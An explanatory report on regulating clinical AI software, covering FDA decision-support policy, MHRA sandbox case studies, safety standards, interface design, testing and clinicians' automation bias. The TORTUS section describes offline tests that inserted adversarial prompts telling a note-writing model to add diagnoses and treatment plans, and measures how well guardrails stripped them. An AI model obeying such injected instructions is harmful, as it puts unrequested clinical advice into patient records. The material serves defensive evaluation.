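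The X-ray tool fails because it analyses an image, and it would fail even if the radiologist checked every film carefully. A program that reads a patient's age, kidney function and current medicines, then recommends a dose from a published guideline, has a better chance. It could show the doctor the guideline and the values it used, so she could work out the dose herself.

The 2026 revision changed how the FDA treats software that gives only one recommendation. In 2022 the agency regarded software as a device if it gave a single answer instead of a list of options. FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) reports that the FDA has removed this wording. If only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise meets the criteria, the FDA now intends to use enforcement discretion, meaning it will not enforce device requirements even though the software may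 still legally be a device. Software that gives a "specific preventive, diagnostic or treatment output or directive" still fails the criterion on recommendations, as it did in 2022, so the blog's lawyers have some reason to call the change confusing.

There is a good argument for the new policy. Suppose a patient's allergies rule out every antibiotic on a guideline except one. Under the 2022 approach, a developer had a reason to list a second drug that it knew to be worse, just to avoid giving a single answer. But under the new policy, the developer will be the first to decide whether only one option is appropriate. According to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Cuts Red Tape on Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the FDA gives examples but does not define "clinically appropriate". The National Law Review adds that the FDA does not explain in the guidance how it will judge this. If the software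 wrongly rules out an antibiotic, the doctor won't see an option that they need to consider.

Lawyers' accounts of how the FDA treats urgent decisions differ more. Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026) reports that the FDA removed its discussion of time-critical decisions and automation bias from the criterion on recommendations. The National Law Review found that most of the language on urgency was gone but at least one passage remained, perhaps by oversight. Jones Day's *A Relaxing 2026?* (2026) says the FDA now weighs urgency under the criterion on independent review, in connection with automation bias. On these accounts, urgency no longer rules out an exemption as clearly as it did in 2022, but it still counts against one.

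Urgency seems to belong under independent review, because a doctor with two minutes can't review an explanation that takes ten to read, however complete it is. The leniency towards single recommendations has limits. Arnold & Porter note that software predicting a time-critical event stays under FDA oversight, and DLA Piper (2026) lists recommendations based on certain clinical images, such as PET scans, among the examples that get no discretion.

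### What the exemption gives up

The exemption leaves room for clinical judgement. Doctors consult textbooks and colleagues without a regulator's permission, and a program that shows its reasoning may deserve similar freedom. Some critics thought even the 2022 guidance was too strict. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports their complaint that the FDA had imposed conditions with no clear basis in the statute and that these conditions held back new products.

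The criterion on independent review concerns what the developer intends the software to make possible. It does not require anyone to show that doctors carry out the review, or that they find mistakes when they do. Once the software qualifies, device law no longer requires the developer to test it before release, investigate complaints or monitor it afterwards. A developer may do all of this anyway, and a hospital may require it by contract.

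Suppose 200 doctors each receive 50 dose recommendations a month from an exempt program. After an update, the program misreads the units for kidney function in 1% of patients, which produces 100 wrong recommendations a month. About 60% of the doctors will see none of them, and about 31% will see exactly one. A doctor who sees one can correct the dose and will probably consider it an isolated error. Only someone who collects reports from all 200 doctors could see the pattern, and device law doesn't make anyone responsible for collecting them.

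This is a reason to keep the exemption narrow but not to abolish it, since a doctor can check a simple guideline lookup in seconds. The case for exemption weakens as the calculation gets harder to follow, because the doctor's review is then a poorer substitute for testing and monitoring.

### TORTUS: output outside an unchanged statement

TORTUS, the British note-writing product, is intended to help licensed professionals produce notes and referral letters. Unlike decision-support software, it is not supposed to give advice, and its manufacturer states that it does not replace professionals' decisions about diagnosis, prescriptions, monitoring or treatment. For MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report* (2026), the company measured how often the product's notes contained material that could influence those decisions. MHRA advised on the approach, but the company ran the tests and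 wrote the account.

A language model drafts each note from a transcript of the consultation. The clinician can type extra information into a context box. The Context Guardrail, a safeguard against adversarial prompts, screens this text first. A second safeguard, the Shell, compares the draft with the transcript and the typed context, then removes or rewrites statements that neither supports. The clinician must review the note before it enters the patient's record.

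To measure out-of-scope output, which it calls "scope drift", TORTUS split each note into short chunks and looked for chunks without support in the transcript or context. It then asked another language model, GPT-5.2, whether each unsupported chunk would change a diagnosis, would start, stop or alter a medicine, or could plausibly affect clinical decisions in some other way. If any answer was yes for any chunk, TORTUS classed the whole note as out of scope.

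The company processed each consultation four times, once for each combination of safeguards on or off. In the offline test, it used simulated consultations and added a prompt to each one. Some of these prompts were instructions to include the most likely diagnosis and a treatment plan. In the live test, it used a shadow deployment on real consultations, so the reruns did not affect care. Precision in the table is the share of chunks that the transcript or context supports.

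| Safeguards on | Out-of-scope notes, offline | Out-of-scope notes, live | Precision, offline | Precision, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 56% | 39% | 0.979 | 0.970 |
| Context Guardrail only | 42% | 30% | 0.984 | 0.971 |
| Shell only | 13% | 17% | 0.997 | 0.990 |
| Both | 10% | 20% | 0.998 | 0.989 |

The Shell accounts for almost all of the fall from 39% to 20% in live use, and it did slightly better alone. The live figure also fell from 39% to 30% with the Context Guardrail alone. The earlier finding that this guardrail had no significant effect in real use is based on a different measure. The company tested the average share of out-of-scope text in a live note, which barely changed, from 2.9% to 2.8%.

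The combined safeguards were also less effective on real consultations, where they removed a little over half of the out-of-scope text, compared with more than four-fifths offline. Real recordings contain background noise, interruptions and people talking over each other, and real users choose among hundreds of note templates. A hospital that saw only the offline results would have expected half as many out-of-scope notes as the live test found.

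A precision of 0.989 is compatible with problems in a fifth of notes, because it means that about 1.1% of chunks lack support, and a note contains many chunks. If a note had 40 chunks and errors fell at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one error. Some of the experts advising MHRA wanted automated transcription to make fewer than one error in 100, while clinicians admitted that they could not guarantee better than 99% accuracy themselves. By that standard the product is close to human performance, though an invented allergy matters far more than a misspelt street name.

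The 39% figure does not mean that 39% of notes contained a diagnosis or treatment advice that the software had made up. In one example, the note recorded advice to seek help if symptoms got worse, which the clinician had not given. In another, it stated that the patient had no known exposure to asbestos, though nobody had established this. The second error is more worrying, because a later doctor might stop considering a lung disease caused by the patient's work.

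GPT-5.2 also seems to have answered "yes" for nearly everything it assessed. In the live test without safeguards, 3.0% of text lacked support and 2.9% counted as out of scope, though the samples differed in size (1,745 and 580). Either almost every invention in a clinical note could affect care, or the questions were too broad to separate serious inventions from trivial ones. It is hard to know which, because TORTUS reports no comparison between GPT-5.2's answers and those of clinicians. One set of offline figures is also inconsistent, since it shows that with both safeguards on, 12% of notes had a problem in the "other" category but only 10% had a problem of any kind.

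A hospital would want to know how many errors reached patients' records and what the notes left out, but the study shows neither. TORTUS measured drafts before clinicians corrected them, and precision counts only what a note contains. If the software omits a penicillin allergy but gets everything else right, the note still scores 1.0.

TORTUS promises in *Hardening The Shell*, a separate account of a shadow deployment covering more than 150,000 consultations, that "no unsupported content makes it into the final note". Its live results for MHRA do not justify that promise, since about 1% of the text was still unsupported with the Shell on.

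Classification depends on intended purpose, as TORTUS itself accepts elsewhere. The company therefore seems too quick to conclude that invented sentences can move a note-writing product into "Class IIa functional territory" by turning it into decision support. A human typist who invents a symptom has made a dangerous mistake, but she has not started practising medicine. The regulatory discussion in the case study report makes a more useful distinction. Manufacturers should treat inventions and omissions as safety problems to control, whereas outputs that they deliberately design to prioritise information or support decisions may extend the intended purpose. A manufacturer that discovers useful but unplanned advice in its notes and decides to leave it there has begun to move from error to deliberate design.

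### Numan: harmless features that add up

A wellbeing product can also become a medical device gradually, as its manufacturer adds features. Numan, a British digital health company, runs a weight-loss programme in which some patients take anti-obesity medication. Its app includes Nu, an AI coach that talks to patients about diet, exercise and habits. Numan regards Nu as a wellbeing product and wanted to know how much it could add before Nu became a medical device.

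For the February 2026 workshop, the company described four versions and proposed a status for each:

| Version of Nu | What the company adds | Numan's proposed status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | General coaching, with no extra patient data | Not a device |
| 2 | Weight, steps, sleep and dietary preferences | Not a device |
| 3 | Blood tests and blood pressure, with explanations that clinicians have checked | Class I device |
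| 4 | Memory of the patient's history, trends and largely autonomous advice | Class II device |

Advice about iron is an example of how the features combine. An article explaining that iron helps the body make red blood cells is general education. Once Nu has a patient's blood test, it can report that her iron is low. It might then suggest a supplement, store that suggestion and comment on her next result. Each step looks minor, but together they amount to interpreting a test, recommending treatment and monitoring the response. Nu might also lack the part of her medical history that explains the result, so confident, personal advice could be wrong.

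The workshop participants were most concerned about software that interprets clinical data for an individual, particularly when it also has memory and gives personal advice. Whether they considered ordinary advice medical depended on its context. They saw a recommendation to walk 10,000 steps as a lifestyle tip for most people, but thought it could be medical advice for someone taking obesity medication.

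MHRA concludes that manufacturers should periodically review how features interact, because reviewing each addition separately may miss the combined risk. For example, the X-ray tool's manufacturer might add a comparison with the patient's last film, then an estimate of the size of the collapse, then a link to guidance on when to insert a drain. Each addition sounds like a convenience, but together they would turn a tool that marks films into one that also helps choose a treatment.

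The Numan evidence is a structured discussion of mostly hypothetical products. A technical fault prevented the planned prototype demonstration, and the participants did not agree on exactly where explanation becomes medical interpretation. The MHRA made no formal ruling on any version. The case supports reviewing the whole product, but another company can't use it to determine where its own boundary lies.

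### Why a disclaimer is not enough

A disclaimer does not change how a chatbot generates its answers, so the chatbot can print "not a substitute for a doctor" above a detailed and mistaken diagnosis. The workshop participants initially treated disclaimers as meaningful signs of a product's purpose, but when they considered realistic products, they gave much more weight to what the software did and how people would use it.

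A technical limit is stronger than a written warning because it acts on the software itself. The X-ray tool's manual might warn against using it on children, but a busy radiographer might never read the warning. If the tool checks the date of birth stored with each image and rejects those of patients under 18, it will exclude children whenever the date is correct. A language model has no such simple field to check. Its manufacturer can restrict it to certain topics, disable diagnostic answers or add something like the Shell, but some unwanted output will probably remain.

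Limits can also have unwanted effects. Workshop participants worried that if the software refused too many requests, patients would turn to general-purpose chatbots with fewer safeguards. Numan's Aegis program classifies Nu's messages for safety after Nu has sent them. The company was also unsure whether using Aegis to control messages in real time would change the product's regulatory position, and the workshop ran out of time to discuss it. Regulators should answer this question soon, because companies might hesitate to add a safeguard that increased their regulatory burden.

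Disclaimers and intended-use statements are still useful as a standard for checking real use. Suppose records from the X-ray tool show that 4,000 of the 100,000 films it processed last year came from children. The manufacturer then knows that the tool is being used outside its stated purpose. It can block those films to protect children from an untested tool. Or it can test the tool on children, seek whatever regulatory assessment the wider use requires, and revise the statement if the results are good. It should block the films during this work, unless a hospital is using them in a properly supervised study.

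Rewriting the intended use statement first would be a mistake. If manufacturers widened it to match what hospitals were already doing, every off-label use would become an approved one without evidence. A temporary restriction may frustrate doctors who find the tool helpful with children, but they can't tell from their good impressions how many collapsed lungs it missed.

Manufacturers have less guidance on subtler changes. TORTUS did not define a rate of out-of-scope notes that should trigger restriction or reclassification, and MHRA accepts that companies need more clarity about how to respond to monitoring results. A reasonable threshold would depend on severity as well as frequency, since one invented drug allergy might justify an investigation while a few harmless errors in job titles might not.

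Clinicians can help only if they know the manufacturer's intended use for the software. Experts advising MHRA suggested publishing the intended-use statement alongside each registration for Class I products, whose statements nobody verifies. A doctor who noticed her note-writing software recommending a drug could then look up the software's stated purpose and report the discrepancy to the manufacturer and MHRA.

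## How is clinician control designed into the software and verified?

The X-ray tool's intended use may require a radiologist to read every film. The manufacturer's software design largely determines whether she reads each one in time, notices when the tool is wrong and can find the control that turns it off. The manufacturer has to test that design before release, including with radiologists.

### Three standards and an AI companion

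Three international standards cover most of this work. Using them is voluntary, but *Towards regulatory compliant lifecycle for AI-based medical devices in EU* (Granlund, Stirbu and Mikkonen, 2024) reports that regulators generally expect it.

| Standard | Current edition | What the manufacturer does under it |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | 2019 | Identifies what could harm patients, reduces the risks and checks that the reductions work |
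| IEC 62304 | 2006, amended in 2015 | Plans, specifies, builds, tests and maintains the software under control |
| IEC 62366-1 | 2015, amended in 2020 | Finds and corrects features of the interface that lead users into mistakes |

The Johner Institute, a German consultancy, thinks the second edition of IEC 62304 may not appear until 2029. It wrote in July 2026 that the committee had received almost 1,500 comments on its 2025 draft and would publish another draft next.

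ISO 14971 has had a companion for machine learning, ISO/TS 24971-2, since June 2026. *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026), a review by the testing and certification organisation NSF, finds that it adds no new process or requirements. Its most useful part is a table of hazards and possible risk controls, including the hazard of overtrust, where users rely on the software too much. The review also finds that the document names problems such as sample size and drift thresholds but rarely explains how to measure them.

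The final draft of the companion excludes devices that use large language models or generative AI (ISO, 2026), so the makers of TORTUS would have to work from ISO 14971 itself. NSF objects that the boundary is unclear, because a language model also meets the document's definition of a machine learning model. A company that used a language model to answer only "collapse" or "no collapse" would have to decide for itself whether the companion applied.

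Granlund and colleagues advise manufacturers to add practices from ISO/IEC 5338, a general standard on the life cycle of AI systems, to their software development. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, has also drafted guidance, *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), that covers the whole life cycle of AI devices.

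### From hazard to residual risk

ISO 14971 defines risk as the combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous situation is one in which someone is exposed to it. With software, the hazard is often information that is late, wrong or missing (IMDRF, 2025).

Consider the version of the X-ray tool that orders the reading list. It sorts films by score, so newer films with higher scores keep overtaking one with a low score. The manufacturer would work through these steps:

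1. **Hazard:** The tool can delay a film because it gave the film the wrong score.
2. **Hazardous situation:** A patient's collapsed lung is on a film that nobody has opened for over an hour.
3. **Harm:** The collapse gets worse before treatment, and the patient may die.
4. **Risk estimate:** The team estimates how often this will happen and how bad it will be, then compares the result with limits it set in advance.
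5. **Risk control:** If the risk is too high, the team changes the design or adds a safeguard.
6. **Check of the control:** The team confirms that the safeguard is in the product, that it works and that it has not created a new hazard.
7. **Residual risk:** The team judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, first for this hazard and then for the whole product, and tells users about what remains.

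A software engineer could easily miss this hazard in the first step, because the list sorts every film as its designers intended. ISO recommends in its draft companion that the risk team include people who know the clinical workflow, and a radiologist who has worked nights would probably think of the hazard.

The estimate starts with the 200 collapsed lungs, out of 2,000, that the tool misses each year across a group of hospitals. If 30% of those films wait for more than an hour, there are 60 hazardous situations a year. If the delay seriously harms 5% of those 60 patients, that is three people a year. The 30% and the 5% are invented, and a manufacturer would need real figures from hospital records and clinical studies.

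IMDRF notes that there is no broad agreement on how to estimate the probability that software will fail, and suggests setting it to 1 and estimating the other factors. This is sensible for coding faults. If a bug could drop a film from the list, the team assumes that it will and asks what would happen to the patient. But the model can miss a collapsed lung without any fault in the code, and the team can test how often this happens. Setting the miss rate to 1 as well would raise the estimate from 3 patients a year to 30, and the higher figure would be of little use in assessing the actual product.

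### Where the clinician's review ranks

ISO 14971 ranks risk controls in order of preference, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (European Parliament and Council, 2017), requires the same order. The manufacturer must first make the design itself as safe as possible, then add protective measures such as alarms for risks it cannot eliminate, and finally provide warnings and, where appropriate, training.

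The safest design for the reading list would show films in order of arrival, which would eliminate the hazard. It would also remove a benefit, because the tool flags 18 of every 20 collapsed lungs and moves them up the list. The Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks only as far as they can without worsening the balance of benefit and risk, so the manufacturer could argue for keeping the sorted list. It might then add a maximum waiting time as a protective measure. The weakest option would be a warning in the manual that unflagged films may show a collapsed lung.

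A clinician's review can fall in either of the two lower ranks. If the manual tells the radiologist to check every output, the manufacturer is relying on information. If the software holds each output until she confirms it, the hold is a protective measure, but it only guarantees that someone clicks. How carefully she looks before clicking depends on her training, time and attention. A risk file that lists "radiologist confirms" as a protective measure may make the safeguard look stronger than it is.

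The manufacturer needs evidence that clinician review works. ISO 14971 requires it to verify the effectiveness of every risk control, including review. Gaube and colleagues similarly judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. Suppose a tool misses 200 collapsed lungs and the manufacturer assumes that radiologists will find 95% of them. That would leave 10 patients undiagnosed. If radiologists actually find 70%, 60 patients would be undiagnosed. Reviewers can also add errors by overruling correct outputs, so the manufacturer should count those too.

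A manufacturer that overestimates how well radiologists catch software faults may build the software less carefully. IEC 62304 sorts software into safety classes A, B and C. Class C, for software that could contribute to death or serious injury, requires the most rigorous development. Since the 2015 amendment, manufacturers can consider risk controls outside the software when choosing the class. If a company counts the radiologist's review as one of these controls without evidence that it catches faults reliably, it may be able to justify a lower class with less documentation and testing, which would leave radiologists with more faults to catch.

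### One hazard, from design to test

Traceability means that anyone can follow a risk from the hazardous situation to the test that shows the control works. Suppose the manufacturer keeps the sorted list and adds a maximum waiting time. Its records might contain this chain:

| Record | Content |
|---|---|
| Hazardous situation | A collapsed lung is on an unflagged film that has waited for over an hour |
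| Cause in the software | The list sorts by score alone, so newer films overtake |
| Risk control | A maximum waiting time |
| Requirement | When an unread film has waited 45 minutes, the software moves it to the top of the list, whatever its score, and shows the waiting time |
| Software test | Replay a busy evening with a low-scoring film that arrives at 21:00, and confirm that it is at the top at 21:45 |
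| User test | Give radiologists a simulated shift with interruptions, and record whether they notice and open the overdue film |
| Residual risk | Some films will still wait too long when more arrive than the staff can read |

The requirement describes something the software can do. No program can guarantee that a radiologist reads every film within an hour, though that would be a better outcome. Suppose 50 films arrive in half an hour after a motorway crash, and one radiologist reads a film every two minutes. By the end of the half hour she has read 15. The other 35 will take her another 70 minutes, so at least one will wait more than an hour, whatever order she reads them in. The manufacturer could add an alert at 60 minutes, but it would help only if the hospital had someone to send.

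The software test should also include awkward cases. A film might arrive without a score, or the server might restart while a film is waiting. The clocks going back in autumn is another case. If the software used local time, a film that arrived at 01:50 would appear to have waited minus 15 minutes after a real wait of 45 minutes, and the software would leave it at the bottom of the list.

The new rule also creates a risk. If ten films become overdue at once, a flagged film that arrives behind them will wait 20 minutes. The team could alternate overdue and flagged films, which would cut that wait to about two minutes but make some overdue films wait longer. ISO 14971 requires the team to look for such side effects before accepting a control.

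Suppose the team replays a year of real arrival times with the control in place and finds that hazardous situations drop from 60 a year to 6. Expected serious harm then falls from three patients a year to about one every three years. That figure also depends on the user test, because a film at the top of the list can still go unread.

The chain is useful long after release. Two years later, a developer may want to raise the limit to 90 minutes because radiologists complain about interruptions. She will see in the records which harm the limit protects patients from and which tests she has to repeat.

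### What the radiologist sees and can do

Much of a clinician's control depends on details of the screen design. *Artificial Intelligence Should Genuinely Support Clinical Reasoning and Decision Making* (Sokol, Fackler and Vogt, 2025) argues that most "decision support" gives doctors ready-made conclusions that compete with their own judgement instead of supporting their decisions. The article is an argument rather than an experiment, but it identifies a problem that designers can address.

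**Showing uncertainty.** If all 116 flags in 1,000 films look the same, the radiologist can't tell which are more likely to be right. The tool might instead separate 30 strong flags, of which 15 are right, from 86 weak ones, of which 3 are right. She could then look first at the films most likely to show a collapse. But she may start to skim the weak flags, which include three patients with a collapsed lung. Any probabilities the tool displays must also match the actual rates. A score of 0.8 is an 80% probability only if about 80% of the films with that score show a collapse, and this can stop being true when the patients change.

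*Functional requirements to mitigate the Risk of Harm to Patients* (García-Gómez, Blanes-Selva and colleagues, 2023) proposes that software withhold a prediction when the patient's data are missing. The same rule could apply to impossible values. In one of the paper's examples, a laboratory reports creatinine, a measure of kidney function, in micromoles per litre when the software expects milligrams per decilitre. A healthy result of 88 would then look like catastrophic kidney failure. The paper suggests stating the expected units and range in a document that accompanies the software, but a check in the software itself would be safer.

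Designers also need to decide what happens when the software gives no answer. If the X-ray tool can't score a blurred film and the list treats "no score" as zero, that film will go to the bottom. The manufacturer should also report how often the tool gives no answer, because a tool that skips the hardest tenth of films will look more accurate on the rest.

The software can hide its mark until the radiologist has recorded her own finding. This should reduce anchoring, the habit of sticking to a first impression, which Sokol and colleagues list among the most common causes of diagnostic error. Some experimental support comes from a 2021 study outside medicine, in which online participants judged meals. Zana Buçinca and colleagues found that designs that made people think first reduced their reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the lowest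 ratings to the designs that worked best. If the method adds ten seconds a film, a radiologist spends nearly three more hours on every 1,000 films. It also fits badly with a sorted list, because she can infer the tool's assessment from a film's position near the top.

The radiologist should be able to reject a flag as quickly as she accepts it, because tired people will agree more often if agreeing takes one click and disagreeing takes five. She should be able to give a reason if she has time. García-Gómez and colleagues also propose an audit trail that records each user, time, input, output and software version, so that investigators can reconstruct what she saw.

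They also propose a "clinicians double-check," in which the user confirms that she accepts the software's limitations before sending it a case. This confirmation may matter in a dispute about responsibility, but it is not a review of the output, which does not exist yet.

When the X-ray tool stops working, the list should return to order of arrival and display a notice. Without the notice, the radiologist would see only that new films had no flags, which also happens when the tool is working and finds nothing to flag.

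### Do explanations help?

An explanation is meant to show how the software reached an output. For images, it is usually a heat map of the areas that most influenced the result. IMDRF counts software with such maps as only partially explained, unlike a decision tree that a user can follow from start to finish.

The best evidence for explanations comes from people inspecting a model, not treating patients. Marco Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin deliberately trained the wolf classifier badly, so that it treated snow as a sign of a wolf. They asked 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning whether they trusted it. After seeing a set of its predictions, including mistakes, 10 trusted it. After also seeing which parts of the pictures had influenced the predictions, only 3 did, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cause rose from 12 to 25. A heat map that kept highlighting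 chest drains could also expose the X-ray tool's shortcut.

A heat map may not reflect what the model has learned. Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this in 2018 by replacing the learned parameters of image models with random numbers, and some explanation methods still produced very similar maps. A manufacturer that wants to offer heat maps could run the same test and drop any method that fails.

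Even an accurate map that highlights the edge of the lung only shows a radiologist where to look, not whether the tool responded to a collapse or a fold of skin. It could also make a wrong flag more persuasive. And if the tool only draws maps on the films it flags, she gets no help with the two collapsed lungs it misses in every 1,000 films. Explanations therefore seem more useful to the manufacturer's testers, who can compare hundreds of maps and look for a pattern, than to a doctor with two minutes for each film. In its draft, ISO treats explanations as part of the interface and recommends that people trained in usability consider how the explanations affect use.

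### Three kinds of test

Besides verification and clinical validation, the manufacturer needs to test usability before release.

| Test | Question | Example for the X-ray tool |
|---|---|---|
| Software verification | Does the software meet its written requirements? | An overdue film moves up after 45 minutes |
| Clinical validation | Does it meet patients' needs in the intended setting? | Patients with a collapsed lung get a diagnosis sooner |
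| Usability validation | Can the intended users operate it safely? | Radiologists notice overdue films and can turn off the sorting |

According to IEC's official summary, *Medical device software* (2006), IEC 62304 does not cover validation or final release of the device, even when the device consists entirely of software. A manufacturer could therefore follow the standard perfectly and still sell a tool that finds collapsed lungs no sooner than before.

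Usability validation uses simulation because the most dangerous situations are rare, and waiting for one to occur in practice would put patients at risk. Under IEC 62366-1, the manufacturer describes the users and their surroundings, identifies the tasks where a mistake could cause harm, and tests early designs while changes still cost little. It then runs a final test with the finished interface. Participating radiologists should get the same training as real users and no hints from the testers.

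Manufacturers often recruit about 15 people from each group of users. If a feature confuses one radiologist in ten, there is a 79% chance that at least one of the 15 will have trouble. A group that size is large enough to find many bad designs but far too small to measure an error rate. Even if all 15 succeed, the true failure rate could be as high as 18%. A manufacturer that relies on clinicians to catch the tool's misses needs a larger study with many more films.

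Simulation can also make people look more careful than they are. Only 2% of real films show a collapse, so a session of 100 films would contain two. Testers usually include more. Participants soon start to expect collapses, and they also know that someone is watching.

IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to deal with use errors but gives them less responsibility for abnormal use, such as deliberately breaking a safety rule. A manufacturer might be tempted to misuse this distinction when a radiologist accepts the fortieth film without looking properly, although the manual says to check every one. Calling that abnormal use would be hard to defend, because people predictably pay less attention to a tool after seeing it get things right all evening, and ISO 14971 covers misuse that a manufacturer can reasonably foresee. The AI companion now lists overtrust as a hazard, which will make it even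 harder to claim that nobody expected it.

### Why test data must stay separate

Developers train the model on one set of films and tune it on a second, for example by choosing the threshold or the best of several versions. They should keep a third set for the final test. IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025) includes independent test data among its principles. The law firm Mason Hayes & Curran explains that this is meant to prevent overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new patients.

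Keeping the tuning films separate from the test films also prevents a team from overstating the tool's accuracy by picking a version that got lucky. Suppose a team builds 20 versions of the X-ray tool, each with a true sensitivity of 90%, and tries them all on the same 100 films of collapsed lungs. If their errors are independent, the best version will score about 95% on average, by luck alone. If the team reports that score, the tool will appear to miss half as many collapsed lungs as it really does. Similar versions share some errors, so the exaggeration would usually be smaller, but only films that played no part in the choice can give a fair estimate.

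The team should put all of a patient's films in the same set, either training or test. If the films are split at random, a patient with five X-rays in a week may have three in training and two in the test, and the model may partly recognise the patient. The team should also test the model on films from at least one hospital that contributed nothing to training, because a model can learn the habits of a particular department.

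ISO advises manufacturers in its draft to set acceptance criteria at the start, since the results could otherwise influence the criteria. For example, a team that hoped for 90% and got 87% might well convince itself that 85% was enough.

Each turn of the lifecycle loop makes this harder. If the manufacturer tests every new version on the same films and keeps the versions that score well, those films gradually become tuning data. The manufacturer therefore needs new films, and experts to label them, for as long as it keeps changing the model.

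### Testing software that changes its answer

Unlike a locked X-ray model, a generative model may write a different note each time from the same conversation, so one good note doesn't show that the model is reliable. If the model omits a penicillin allergy in 5% of attempts, a single test will miss the omission 95% of the time. The team would need to run the same conversation 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. For a fault that occurs in 1% of attempts, the team would need 299 runs.

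With 200 test conversations and 59 runs of each, someone has to assess 11,800 notes. Another language model can mark them more quickly, but the manufacturer then has to show that the model's marks agree with clinicians' marks.

Requirements also need a different form, because no single correct note exists to compare with the output. The manufacturer can specify facts that every acceptable note must contain and statements that none may contain. For example, it could script a conversation in which the patient mentions a penicillin allergy once, in passing, and require the allergy to appear in every version of the note. It should then vary the wording, accent and background noise. Running the model on its most predictable setting reduces variation between attempts but may hide faults that would appear if hospitals use a different setting.

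The manufacturer should report results for the worst conversations as well as the average. A 1% omission rate could mean that every conversation has a small risk, or that the software fails every time with one conversation in 100, perhaps because the patient speaks through an interpreter. In the second case, the manufacturer could warn doctors and block the software in those consultations until it has a fix.

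### Working in small steps

The standards describe planning, requirements, design, coding and testing in that order, but they allow manufacturers to repeat stages. Granlund and colleagues explain that device rules leave manufacturers free to choose their own development model. The Johner Institute confirms that IEC 62304 permits iteration, though it complains that the order of the chapters suggests otherwise. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council define risk management as a "continuous iterative process" over the device's whole life.

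A team can work in cycles of a few weeks if it keeps the records consistent. Suppose an early user test shows that radiologists don't notice the small clock symbol on overdue films. The team replaces it with a coloured bar that shows the waiting time. In the same cycle, it updates the requirement, checks whether the bar could hide part of the image, repeats the affected software tests and plans another user test. The team must bring every record up to date before it releases the bar, but it doesn't have to redo the whole project.

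Automation can do some of this. Granlund and colleagues describe RegOps, a practice that builds compliance checks into the tools developers already use. Such a system could block a release if any requirement lacked a passing test. The approach comes from a medical software company where one of the three authors works, and the paper doesn't compare it with other ways of working. The automated checks also can't determine whether a test is adequate, so a test that only opens the reading list and confirms that it isn't blank would count as a pass.

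They also describe a clash between developers, who want to release each feature as soon as it is ready, and regulatory staff, who are used to documents and board approval. Each side finds the other frustrating. Some delay is unavoidable, because a team can rerun thousands of software tests overnight but can't recruit 15 radiologists every fortnight. The practical answer is to build and verify in short cycles, and to validate with users and clinical data before each release that could affect patients.

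## Do clinicians catch the software's errors?

A manufacturer that counts clinicians' review as a risk control needs to know what share of the software's errors they will catch. In several experiments, clinicians did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. They can still do better on average with the software, because its advice is usually right.

### Nurses with a right and a wrong algorithm

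Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025), in *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, tested 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant rated their concern about 10 historical patients on a scale from 0 to 10. A good rating was high for a patient about to need emergency care and low for one who was not. Everyone saw the patients' vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, participants also saw an algorithm's prediction of the percentage chance of an emergency, its annotations on the relevant data, both or neither.

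Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% when the algorithm was most wrong, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). A share of right answers can't fall by more than 100%, so the percentages must refer to another scale, perhaps the distance between a rating and the ideal one. The annotations had very little influence. Participants followed the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, even when the data beside it didn't support it.

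Most of the participants were undergraduates, and the 12 licensed nurses were too few to show how experienced staff would do. Participants also rated patients on a screen, whereas a worried nurse on a ward can check on the patient in person. But the sample is large for this kind of study, and the harm appeared with each version of the technology.

Morey and colleagues propose two minimum requirements for evaluating such software. Evaluators should measure people and AI together, and they should include cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. The second requirement matters because the software makes few errors on ordinary cases. The X-ray tool misses 2 collapsed lungs in 1,000 films, so a study of 500 ordinary films would contain one miss on average. A manufacturer could get excellent results from that study and learn almost nothing about whether radiologists catch misses.

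### An average can rise while detection gets worse

Suppose a doctor diagnoses 1,000 patients alone, then an identical group with software that is right 90% of the time. The table shows how many diagnoses she gets right each time. The numbers are invented.

| | Software right (900 patients) | Software wrong (100 patients) | All 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor alone | 690 | 60 | 750 |
| Doctor with software | 810 | 30 | 840 |

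With the software, 90 more patients get the right diagnosis. A trial that reported only the total would correctly show an improvement. But the doctor fails to correct 70 of the software's 100 errors, and she would have misdiagnosed only 40 of those patients on her own. A risk file that relies on her to catch errors should therefore use a catch rate of 30%, not 84%.

The clinician is still better off with the software unless it is wrong in more than about 31% of cases. Evidence of automation bias is therefore not enough by itself to show that a hospital should avoid AI, but it does mean the hospital can't rely on her to catch the errors that remain.

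### Mammograms and biased models

Two experiments from 2023 established much of this. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. Each suggestion was a BI-RADS category, a standard rating of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a narrative review of AI and clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly:

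| Radiologists' experience | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the mammograms wrong when the suggestion was wrong. These figures don't transfer directly to a hospital, because the researchers invented the suggestions and made 30% of the later ones wrong, a very high error rate for a product in use. The percentages also compare right suggestions with wrong ones, so they don't show how the same radiologists would have rated those mammograms with no suggestion.

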